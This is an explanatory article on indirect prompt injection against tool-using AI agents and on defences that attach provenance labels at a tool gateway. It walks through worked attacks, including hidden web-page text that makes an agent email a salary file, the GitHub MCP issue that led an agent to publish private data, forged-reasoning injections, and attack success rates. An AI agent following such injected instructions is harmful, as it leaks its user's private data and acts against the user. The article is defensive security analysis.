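# Prompt injection, tool misuse by AI agents, and provenance labels at the tool gateway

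## How text on a web page can drive an agent's tools, and what a provenance label is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. Often the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will later fetch it, such as on a web page, in an email, or in a bug report. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

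Prompt injection can make a chatbot give a bad answer. It can do more harm through an agent, which is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. An injected instruction can make the agent use privileged tools, meaning those that read private data, change something or send data out. Model developers do not expect training to eliminate the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

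Much recent work therefore puts the defence outside the model. One approach gives each piece of content a provenance label, which is machine-readable metadata that records where the content came from and is kept apart from the text. Ordinary code checks the label before a privileged tool runs. A natural place to attach and check labels is the tool gateway, a program that relays every call and result between the agent and its tools.

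### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from its own instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. Until the conversation grows too long, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a sentence from the second tool result is still in the prompt when the fortieth is added.

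Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague, Ana. The agent has tools to fetch pages, read the user's files and send email. The task needs only two calls, a fetch and a send. But the page's author has hidden an instruction in white type on a white background to copy the summary to a second address and attach the user's salary file. The fetch tool returns the instruction with the rest of the page, and the harness appends it all to the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, it opens the file and emails it with the summary to both Ana and the attacker. Each call is well formed and uses a tool that the user chose to provide.

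### One stream of text

In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers fixed this by passing user input as a parameter, which the database engine never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and instructions and data are both part of that text.

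Developers use special tokens to mark whether each passage in a prompt comes from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority than the user's words. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these markers affect what happens inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Since the text was always the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in the marker for tool output and found that the style of the writing had more effect than the marker. In four open-weight models, the probes still gave the text a 76–88% probability of being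 user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

A plain sentence saying that the next passage came from the user had a similar effect. The researchers tried 1,000 times to make an agent upload a secret file, varying how the surrounding text presented the command. The success rate rose from 2% for commands that measured as least user-like on the probes to 70% for those that measured as most user-like. The probing covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is not direct evidence about the largest models.

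Current models resist familiar attacks. In a related test by Ye and colleagues, an ordinary injected command succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one of the models. Adding forged reasoning, written in the style of the model's own working notes, raised success to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise known attacks but not to track who was speaking. If they are right, a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can rephrase.

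An injection can also look like ordinary text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like routine correspondence about a restructuring, with a few action items, and mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to submit employee details to a compliance system. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says that filters meant to separate malicious text from ordinary text usually miss such attacks, because they have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

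### The confused deputy

The harm depends on whose permissions the agent uses. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an earlier case of the same problem at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, but no way to indicate which it was using.

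The agent in the web-summary example is in the same position as the compiler. It follows the page author's instruction with the user's authority, using the user's credentials to open the file and the user's account to send the mail. To the mail server, this looks like a valid request from a legitimate customer.

Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a separate token of authority for each file, so that it could not use one party's permission on another's behalf. David C thinks this would not fix a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable", and recommends limiting what the deputy can do. He also cites a rule of thumb from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that has read a stranger's web page could then do only what the stranger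 may do, so it could not open the salary file. Taken strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from emailing Ana from the user's account, which was the task. Much of the engineering in this field aims to allow that email while keeping the file private.

### When an agent is exposed, and how often

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is at risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The web-summary agent has all three. Removing either its file tool or every outbound channel would prevent it from leaking the salary file. Outbound channels are hard to list in full, though, because even loading an image from an attacker's server can send data in the image's address.

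The test does not cover sabotage, which requires neither private data nor a reply to the attacker. The Agents Rule of Two, a broader version of the test, does cover it. Under this rule, as summarised in a Sophos-sponsored article in SC Media, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change state externally. But according to the same article, the capabilities people most want from agents push them past that limit.

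Users can assemble the dangerous combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for agents to list and call tools on servers, and Willison criticizes it for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A single server can also be enough. GitHub's could read public issues and private repositories, and publish the private contents.

In April 2026 Google published a study of injected text in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for known injection phrases, had the Gemini model classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, notices meant to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February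 2026, but Google gave no base figure. It judged the attacks unsophisticated and mostly the work of individual site owners running experiments or pranks.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 crawl. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. This is a lower bound, because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording, and a site can show crawlers a clean page and serve its injection only to AI agents. Including results from two other search services, about 70% of all the injections were in places a browser never displays, such as response headers and comments in the page's code.

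The team also gave 100 of these pages to 13 models to summarise. On pages stripped to plain text, the models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time overall, and small models did so 8% of the time. With the markup left in, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, partly because some models failed on the longer input. In six cases a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. None of these models had tools, so the figures measure susceptibility to injection, not actual theft. Together the two studies show that people already put injected instructions on web pages, mostly for purposes other than hijacking tools. Neither study could examine email or private documents, where an attacker can target a specific person.

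### What passes through a tool gateway

The model receives tool results as text, but the code that ran the tool has access to much more information. Bolin shows that in Codex every tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it, so a program can match result to tool without consulting the model. A gateway can also log which server answered, which web address it fetched and whose credentials went with the request. It can log the credentials for each call because the July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) treats them as an input to each request rather than a property of the connection. In the web-summary case, the gateway therefore has a record that one result came from an outside website and another from the user's private drive, and text on the page cannot change that record.

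The record has limits. A web address identifies a site, but the injection may come from someone else who can post there. In the Common Crawl sample of Khodayari and colleagues, about 19% of injections were in job adverts, comments and other material the site's operator had not written. The gateway also cannot determine why the model made a call. Some calls may bypass the gateway entirely. Codex, for example, has its own tool for running shell commands, and a gateway installed only in front of MCP servers would not handle those calls.

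Gateways already apply simpler controls than labels. The SC Media article describes a broker that holds the credentials, makes each outside request in a fixed format and returns only the parsed answer. It also has a rule for each tool that permits or denies its use. Such a rule can only allow or forbid email outright, whereas labels let the gateway decide based on what the agent has read.

### Labels and how they combine

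An integrity label records how much to trust the source of a piece of content. In the simplest scheme, its value is either trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see the content, for instance as a list of readers. The theory for combining these labels goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model of secure information flow. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts that model among the foundations of provenance work on agents.

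A lattice here is a set of labels ordered from less to more restrictive, in which any two labels have a unique least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. This is their join, written ⊔. Information may flow only towards labels that are equally or more restrictive, and anything computed from two inputs takes the join of their labels. If a label is a pair (i, R), with i the integrity value and R the set of permitted readers, the rule is

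(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is untrusted if either value is. One untrusted ingredient makes the mixture untrusted, and only people who may read both ingredients may read the result. Security engineers call this spread of a label to everything derived from the labelled content taint.

A language model complicates the rule, because nobody can reliably tell from outside which inputs shaped a given sentence of output. The cautious assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. The gateway then keeps one context label for the whole session, the join of all the labels so far. Here is the attack on the web-summary agent, assuming that the user's request contains nothing confidential:

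| What enters the context | Its own label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | trusted, anyone may read | trusted, anyone may read |
| The web page | untrusted, anyone may read | untrusted, anyone may read |
| The salary file | trusted, only the user may read | untrusted, only the user may read |

A source is a place where untrusted or private content enters the system. A sink is a tool call where that content could do harm, such as a call to the email tool. OpenAI uses the same terms to describe its own defences, saying that an attacker needs a source to influence the system and a sink that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

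A policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, checks the labels at the sink. One possible rule is that every recipient must be among the permitted readers. This rule allows the summary to go to Ana after the second row of the table but blocks any email after the third, so the attack stops the summary from being sent but doesn't leak the file. The rule would not stop an injected instruction to delete next week's calendar, because the deletion discloses nothing. A stricter rule, that privileged tools run only while the context is trusted, would block both the deletion and the reading of the file. It would also block the email the user wanted sent to Ana, because the context has been untrusted since the page arrived.

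Labels in this scheme can only become more restrictive, so a long session can end with nearly every useful action blocked. Working systems therefore need deliberate exceptions. Endorsement raises the trust level of some content, and declassification allows more people to see it. Systems usually do either by showing a person the pending action and asking for approval.

### Assigning, carrying and enforcing

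The system has to assign a label when content enters, keep it for as long as the content or anything derived from it survives, and enforce it when a tool call reaches a sink. Any of these steps can fail even if the other two work. An administrator may mark a company wiki as trusted although any contractor can edit it. An agent may save notes from an untrusted page to a file and read them back the next day as the user's own document. Even within one session, Bolin notes, Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary once it passes a size limit. Labels attached to individual messages are then lost. Enforcement can also miss content that never enters the context. If the email tool accepts a file's name and attaches the file itself, the policy engine has to look up the file's label.

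Someone might also tamper with the record. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on provenance and tracing and found that few reported traces that would reveal later changes.

A harness can put markers around a tool result and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. David C agrees that this makes attacks harder, but the model still has to weigh the warning against text the attacker wrote. Unlike this warning, a label held as metadata does not depend on the model's judgement. If the hidden paragraph says it is trusted, that has no effect on the policy engine, which does not read the paragraph.

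However, labels control only actions. If the hidden text told the model to praise a product, the summary would still go only to Ana, but it would include the praise. Neither the rule on recipients nor the rule on privileged tools could identify the slanted sentence.

### Measuring a defence

Blocking every tool call would stop every attack, so a defence must be scored on usefulness as well as security. The usual test bed is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a bank and a travel agency, where an agent with working tools attempts realistic tasks. The first version had 97 user tasks and paired them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In each case, the benchmark plants an injection in a place an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated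 world, for example whether money was transferred. The benchmark uses code rather than a language model as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any adversarial side effect. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. For the web-summary agent, these figures would show how often Ana gets the summary when there is no attack, how often she gets it and nothing else happens when the page is hostile, and how often the salary file is sent out.

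The 2024 scores are for models long since replaced, but one result is directly relevant to labels. In a simple defence, the agent chose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted data and was then locked out of the rest. This cut attack success to 7.5%, largely because many of the tasks only read data while the attacks needed to write or send. The defence could not help in the 17% of cases where the user's task already required the tools that the attack would use. The email to Ana is such a case, because the agent and the attacker both need the email tool. A check on the recipient and on the label of the outgoing data can distinguish the user's email from the attacker's.

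Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, and they intended others to add attacks aimed at each new defence. Their benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairings of task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes third-party instructions that help the agent do its job. A defence that discards every instruction from an untrusted source therefore loses utility on AgentDyn.

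## The GitHub MCP server attack and a gateway that labels the whole session

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs hijacked a working agent, much as in the web-summary example. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger's post on a public page led the agent to publish its user's salary. The attack needed only the tools of GitHub's official MCP server and did not depend on a bug in it. A year later, Ntousakis's master's thesis at Brown University, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), used the same attack to test SAMOS, a gateway that keeps one confidentiality label for a whole session.

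### The attack, call by call

GitHub keeps software projects in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository and open an issue on it, which is a post that reports a bug or requests a change. Only people the owner admits can read a private repository. The user in Invariant's demonstration had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories, and had connected GitHub's MCP server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server can reach private data because it works through the user's account.

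The attacker only had to open an issue on the game's repository, worded like a fan's suggestion. The attacker complained that "the author is not widely recognized" (quoted by Willison in *GitHub MCP Exploited*) and proposed reading all the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author to the README, the page that introduces a project. In the version Ntousakis gives, the attacker also asked for a list of the author's other projects and added that the author did not care about privacy.

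The attack took effect only when the user asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. Ntousakis names the calls that followed.

| Call | What it did | Permission it used | What a gateway could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` on the public repository | Put the attacker's text into the context | Reading public issues, which anyone may do | The repository is public, and the user did not write this issue |
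| `list_repositories` | Returned the names of all the user's repositories | The user's right to see their own private repositories | Some of the names belong to private repositories |
| `get_file_contents` on each repository | Put private READMEs into the context | The user's right to read private files | The file is private, and the session already contains a stranger's text |
| `create_or_update_file` on the public repository | Published the private details | The user's right to change the public repository | The destination is public, and the session now contains private text |

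The user might have wanted any one of these calls on another day, and the account's permissions covered all four. As with Hardy's compiler, checking each request against the caller's permissions finds nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the sequence. A gateway in front of the MCP server could not have checked whether the user wanted these calls, because the user's request goes to the model and not to the gateway. But it could have compared each new call with the earlier calls and results. It also had the name of each issue's author, because GitHub returns that name with the issue. GitHub's own later gateway filters by author.

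For the last step, Invariant describes a pull request (a proposed change that others can review), while Ntousakis describes a commit to the README. Pull requests are made of commits, so both may be right, and either would be public. The published text contained the user's salary, a plan to move to South America, and information about private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star.

The user could have stopped this, because Claude Desktop requires confirmation of every tool call by default, but Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers believe careful checking would have prevented the leak. Even a careful user would have had to approve the calls one at a time, though, and most of them look routine.

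Invariant recommended giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and published a rule for enforcing this while the agent runs. The rule compares the arguments of any two repository calls in a session and raises a violation if they name different repositories or owners. It would have stopped the attack at the first attempt to open a file in a second repository. The rule needs no labels because it treats public and private repositories alike, so it also stops an agent from comparing two public projects or copying a fix from one private project to another. Since it covers only repository calls, it would not stop an agent from reading one private repository and posting the contents to a chat channel through a different server. A gateway needs information about what is private to tell these cases apart.

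### How often injected text leads to action

Invariant argued that safety training could not be enough, because a recent, carefully trained model had followed a fairly simple injection. Models have improved a good deal since then, so it matters how often they still act on injected text.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in August, distinguishes between a tool result leading the model to propose a call and the software around the model letting that call run. An ordinary agent treats these as one step. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only from a search result, so tool output has to shape the call. If the same result contains a request to send a copy to someone else, that request also shapes a call, but one the user never authorised.

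The researchers' system, SARA, sits between the agent and its tools and decides which proposed calls may run. It first turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted kinds of operation and their targets. After each tool result, a separate model call that is not given the user's goal checks whether the text alone would prompt a specific tool call. If it would, SARA records the tool and the argument values and reviews every later call that has side effects. A call passes only if it falls within the contract, the objects it depends on come from earlier authorised calls, and each of its arguments is supported by the request or by those calls. If an address first appeared as part of an instruction in a tool result, its reappearance in a later result does not count as support.

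The tests used 3,528 attack cases from AgentDojo and 5,202 from AgentDyn. The researchers phrased each attacker's goal in four standard ways, for example as a system message or as advice on using a tool.

| Model | AgentDojo: attack success without SARA | With SARA | AgentDyn: attack success without SARA | With SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.79% | 0.06% | 16.07% | 0.17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 33.28% | 0.62% | 30.91% | 0.63% |
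| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.02% | 1.64% | 5.19% | 1.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.71% | 0.00% | 18.32% | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.64% | 0.00% | 9.30% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.26% | 0.03% | 21.74% | 0.13% |

Without SARA, the model's proposed actions run unchecked, so those columns come closest to showing how often injected text leads to harmful action. For most of these models, it does so between a tenth and a third of the time. Llama 3.1 8B looks safer only because it is less capable. Between 19% and 35% of its tool calls ended in errors, and many runs failed before the attack could take effect.

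The study also tested spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text inside the prompt. On AgentDojo, it lowered attack success from 15.79% to 13.29% for GPT-4o-mini and from 33.28% to 26.16% for Gemini. SARA did far better by checking calls outside the agent and tracking where each action came from. When the researchers switched off that tracking, attack success with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 3.37%.

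In the tests with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, SARA lowered agents' task completion rate by 6 to 12 percentage points when there was no attack. On attack tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it roughly doubled the text the models processed. It offers no formal guarantee because language models make its judgements. The study used the same four phrasings throughout and did not let an attacker adapt to SARA.

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the figures for leading models are much lower. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives a success rate of 2.0% for attackers allowed 15 attempts on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 5.5%. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that the test used 1,130 attacks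 in 28 scenarios. It gives success rates of 0.2% for a single attempt on Opus 5 and 20.0% for 15 attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now covers newer models, using test items that the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's results for 15 attacks. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that runs an open-weight model behind its own tools may therefore face something close to the 2025 problem.

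Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's robustness to indirect injection at 97.13% in October. The implied failure rate of just under 3% is hard to compare with Gray Swan's. In a June comparison of what the laboratories publish, VentureBeat found that OpenAI relied on an internal test of connectors, while Anthropic used Gray Swan's attacks and its own browser test.

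The ranking of one company's models can change from test to test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate than its Sonnet 5, at 2.0% against 5.9%. On Anthropic's browser test, without extra safeguards, Sonnet 5 had the lower rate, at 0.93% against 3.7%. When Anthropic added its Auto Mode, which scans incoming content for injections and blocks dangerous actions before they run, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but if attacks still worked in 1% of such scenarios, a set of 129 would show no successes about a quarter of the time.

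Attacks also succeed more often when attackers can retry. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that attacks almost never worked in some scenarios but worked within a few attempts in others.

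A human attacker can look for weak spots. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition to hijack agents without the user noticing. Its 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that they broke every model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar weakness in small models trained to resist injection. Stock attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen as weak spots.

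Opening a GitHub issue is free, and an attacker can post the same one on thousands of projects. If the 0.2% success rate for a single attempt applied here, 10,000 agents reading one such issue each would produce about 20 successful attacks. Better models make each attack less likely to work, but there is still a case for a check that does not depend on the model.

### How SAMOS labels a session

SARA can take into account what the user wanted, but only by having a model interpret the request. SAMOS gives this up so that ordinary code can apply its rule the same way every time. The user installs SAMOS by replacing the MCP servers with the gateway in the configuration of the application that runs the agent. The gateway registers those servers, offers their tools to the agent as a single list and relays every call.

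Each tool has two annotations, read confidentiality and write confidentiality, which are high if the tool reads from or writes to private places and low if those places are public. The tool's developer sets both values, and whoever deploys the server can change them. Other systems label individual pieces of data, which allows finer decisions, but Ntousakis labels tools because labelling data that finely is hard at scale.

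A tool can also have up to five optional annotations for the network addresses, files, environment variables, other programs and software libraries it uses. An administrator could use these to let private data reach a low-confidentiality tool only if that tool has no access to files or the network.

The gateway keeps a confidentiality label, s, for the session and updates it after each call. The next tool has a read label, r, and a write label, w. For all three labels, low ranks below high. The gateway can use s in two ways.

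- **Check at the write:** allow the call only if s ≤ w. A session that has read private data may not write to a public place.
- **Check at the read:** allow the call only if r ≤ s. A session that has read public data may not go on to read private data.

The check at the write is a simpler form of the recipient rule from the web-summary example. Ntousakis's replay of the GitHub attack uses the check at the read, which stops the attack at a different point.

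| Call | Check at the write only | Check at the read, as in the SAMOS replay |
|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` on the public repository | Allowed; session is low | Allowed; session becomes low |
| `get_file_contents` on a private repository | Allowed; session becomes high | Blocked |
| `create_or_update_file` on the public repository | Blocked | Never reached with private text |

Either check keeps the private file off the public page. Blocking the read also keeps the private text out of a context that a stranger has influenced. The later check lets the text into that context, so it protects the text only if the administrator has labelled every outbound channel correctly.

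The thesis does not fully specify how session labels work. Ntousakis describes a new session as low in one place and as untainted in another. If the session started low, the check at the read would never let it open a private file unless the user had declared the session high beforehand. The replay therefore makes better sense if the session starts untainted and the first call sets its label. Ntousakis also says that each later call updates the session to the new confidentiality level. Taken literally, this means a session that had read a private file would become low again on reading a public issue, and a check at the write would then let the private text out. Taking the join of the old and new labels avoids this, because a high session then stays high.

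The replay also omits a label for `list_repositories`, although the names of private projects can themselves be secret. If an administrator marked that tool as low, the agent could collect the names and publish them without opening a private file, and the attacker had requested such a list. Marking it as high would move the block one call earlier.

### Tools that reach both public and private repositories

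Giving each tool a single label works badly for GitHub's server because `get_file_contents` reads both public and private files. A low label would let the attack through, while a high label would stop the agent from reading files in the repository whose issues it was asked to address. Ntousakis proposes two solutions.

One option is to change the tool so that each response states whether the repository is public or private. The gateway then applies the rule to that value instead of a fixed label for the tool. This is accurate for each call, but someone has to modify the server. Because the label arrives with the data, the gateway must also hold the response back from the model until it has checked the label. This works for reads, but when a tool publishes or deletes something, the label arrives after the action has already happened.

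The other solution is to split the tool into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`, each with a fixed label. The gateway can then block a private read before it happens, and an administrator can work out in advance what a policy permits. Ntousakis concedes that this makes the tools more complex and relies on the agent choosing the right one. In an attack, the agent is following the attacker's instructions and could pass the name of a private repository to `get_public_file`. The split is therefore safe only if the server makes `get_public_file` refuse private repositories.

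A gateway could also check for itself whether a repository is private before relaying a read or a write. It could take the repository's name from the call's arguments and look it up through GitHub's API. However, someone would have to write such a lookup for every service, whereas annotations are meant to work for any server.

### When public does not mean untrusted

SAMOS has no integrity label. It blocks the GitHub attack because the stranger's text is also public, so the low label for public data serves as an untrusted label. Data on GitHub is often both public and untrusted, but in some important cases data has only one of these properties.

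An email inbox is private, but anyone can write to it. If an agent reads a hostile email through a tool with a high read label, the session's label becomes high and the check at the read permits every further private read. A check at the write would still keep the contents out of public places, but it would not stop the agent from deleting private files or copying them to a shared private folder that the sender can open. The same applies to an issue on a private repository that a contractor can edit. A public source can also be trustworthy. The user wrote the public README for the Pacman game, but reading it would bar the agent from the user's private code for the rest of the session.

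A more serious gap is that the gateway doesn't stop sabotage of the public project. Suppose the attacker's issue asks the agent to add a software package that the attacker controls. The agent reads from a public source and writes to a public one, so both checks pass. In Ntousakis's version, the user told the agent to address the issues, so a change to the public code is expected. An integrity label would at least give the gateway a reason to refer the change to a person.

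The rule also blocks legitimate tasks. Suppose a public issue reports a crash caused by a bug in a private library. The agent has to read the issue, find the bug in the private code and commit a fix there. No private text leaves the library, and a check at the point of writing would allow every step, but SAMOS blocks the task when the agent opens the library. A user who foresaw the need could declare the session high at the start.

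For sensitive work that needs public information, Ntousakis proposes as future work that a second agent fetch it in a separate low session. That agent would still have to pass its findings back, and if they included the stranger's wording, they would also include the injection. Another option is to ask the user for approval when the session crosses from public to private. This would interrupt the user far less often than Claude Desktop's default of requiring confirmation for every call, but the user would still have to recognise an unwanted read.

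### Annotations, honest tools and the evidence

SAMOS assumes that tools behave as described and do not leak data. A server that secretly sends its input elsewhere would defeat the labels, because the gateway has no record of what a tool does after receiving a call. As a partial remedy, Ntousakis proposes running each server in a container that grants only the capabilities in its annotations, so a tool for adding numbers would have no network access. This limits a bad tool only if someone other than its author has checked the annotations.

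Ntousakis names manual annotation as the main limitation. According to the thesis, more than 16,000 MCP servers are registered. Somebody would have to label each server's tools, and two people may label the same tool differently. With only two levels, an administrator also cannot separate a salary file from an unreleased game, or one client's data from another's. Ntousakis hopes to infer annotations automatically from a server's source code, deployment files and runtime behaviour.

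The only evidence for the design is the GitHub case, which shows that a gateway can stop this attack using information it already has or could easily obtain, without relying on the model to recognise an injection. Ntousakis also claims that SAMOS preserves the server's original functionality, but the thesis doesn't report how many legitimate tasks were completed or blocked, measure delay, or test attacks designed to evade the labels. AgentDyn includes a set of GitHub tasks, so it would be well suited to measuring how much ordinary work the check at the read prevents.

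## FIDES: labels on tool results, checked before each tool call

SAMOS has no integrity label, so it cannot stop a stranger's issue from sabotaging a public project. Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) gives every tool result an integrity label and a confidentiality label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory and tests a research version. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental release of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's open-source toolkit for building agents.

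In Agent Framework, FIDES is middleware, which is code that the framework runs before and after every tool call. It does a gateway's job inside the agent's program, so it can cover local tools as well as MCP servers. After each call, it labels the result and updates the context label. Before the next call, it compares the context label with limits the tool's developer declared.

### How a result gets its label

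Microsoft's documentation gives integrity two values. Content is trusted if the developer controls it, like an internal database, and untrusted if an outsider could have written it, like an email or a web page. The three confidentiality levels are public, private, and `user_identity`, which is for credentials and personal data. When labelled content is combined, the result takes the stricter integrity value and the stricter confidentiality level.

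A result can get its label in three ways, in this order of priority:

- The tool labels each item it returns. A tool that reads GitHub issues can mark each one untrusted, because anyone may write an issue, and then mark it public or private according to the repository.
- The developer declares one integrity value for everything the tool returns, using a setting called `source_integrity`. This suits a tool that fetches web pages.
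- The result inherits the combined label of the tool's inputs. This suits a tool that only transforms what it receives, such as a translator.

Labelling each item solves the problem that SAMOS had with GitHub's `get_file_contents`, which reads both public and private files. For any tool that brings in outside content, it is unsafe to let the result inherit the label of the tool's input. A web address supplied by the user is trusted, but the page at that address may not be trustworthy.

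### The limits a tool declares

Developers protect a sink with two settings. If a tool has `accepts_untrusted=False`, FIDES refuses to run it while the context is untrusted. The other setting, `max_allowed_confidentiality`, caps how sensitive the context may be when the tool runs. The cap would be public for a tool that posts public comments, and might be private for one that writes to an internal store.

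Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues, with tools to read issues, post comments, and read and write files. A stranger's bug report ends with an instruction to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post its contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, and the context is then both untrusted and private. The comment tool is capped at public data, so FIDES blocks the comment. FIDES also blocks file writes when the context is untrusted, so the issue cannot make the agent change the code. This closes the gap in SAMOS.

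Microsoft gives the agent the writing tool so that it can correct obvious typos, but this protection requires a person's approval for even those corrections once the agent has read any issue, malicious or not.

The comment tool is less well protected. Microsoft's announcement says FIDES blocks comments while any untrusted content is in scope, but the configuration it includes sets only the public cap. A hostile issue could therefore still make the agent post any public text, such as a link to malware.

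### The web-summary agent, call by call

Suppose the web-summary agent's fetch tool marks pages as untrusted and public, and its file tool marks the salary file as trusted and private. The email tool has a public cap because the agent can email anyone. The last two columns show whether FIDES would let the agent send an email at each point, first with only the cap and then with `accepts_untrusted=False` added.

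| What enters the context | Its label | Context label afterwards | Email allowed: public cap only | Email allowed: cap, and no untrusted context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | trusted, public | trusted, public | Yes | Yes |
| The page, from `fetch_page` | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | Yes | No |
| The salary file, from `read_file`, if the agent follows the hidden text | trusted, private | untrusted, private | No | No |

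Under either configuration, an agent that has opened the salary file can no longer email anyone, so the attack fails. The stricter configuration also blocks the legitimate email to Ana, because the label depends on where the page came from, not on whether it contains an injection.

The stricter configuration is still useful because the cap only prevents the disclosure of private data. With the cap alone, the page's author could make the agent send Ana a phishing link from the user's account.

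### Hiding the page from the main model

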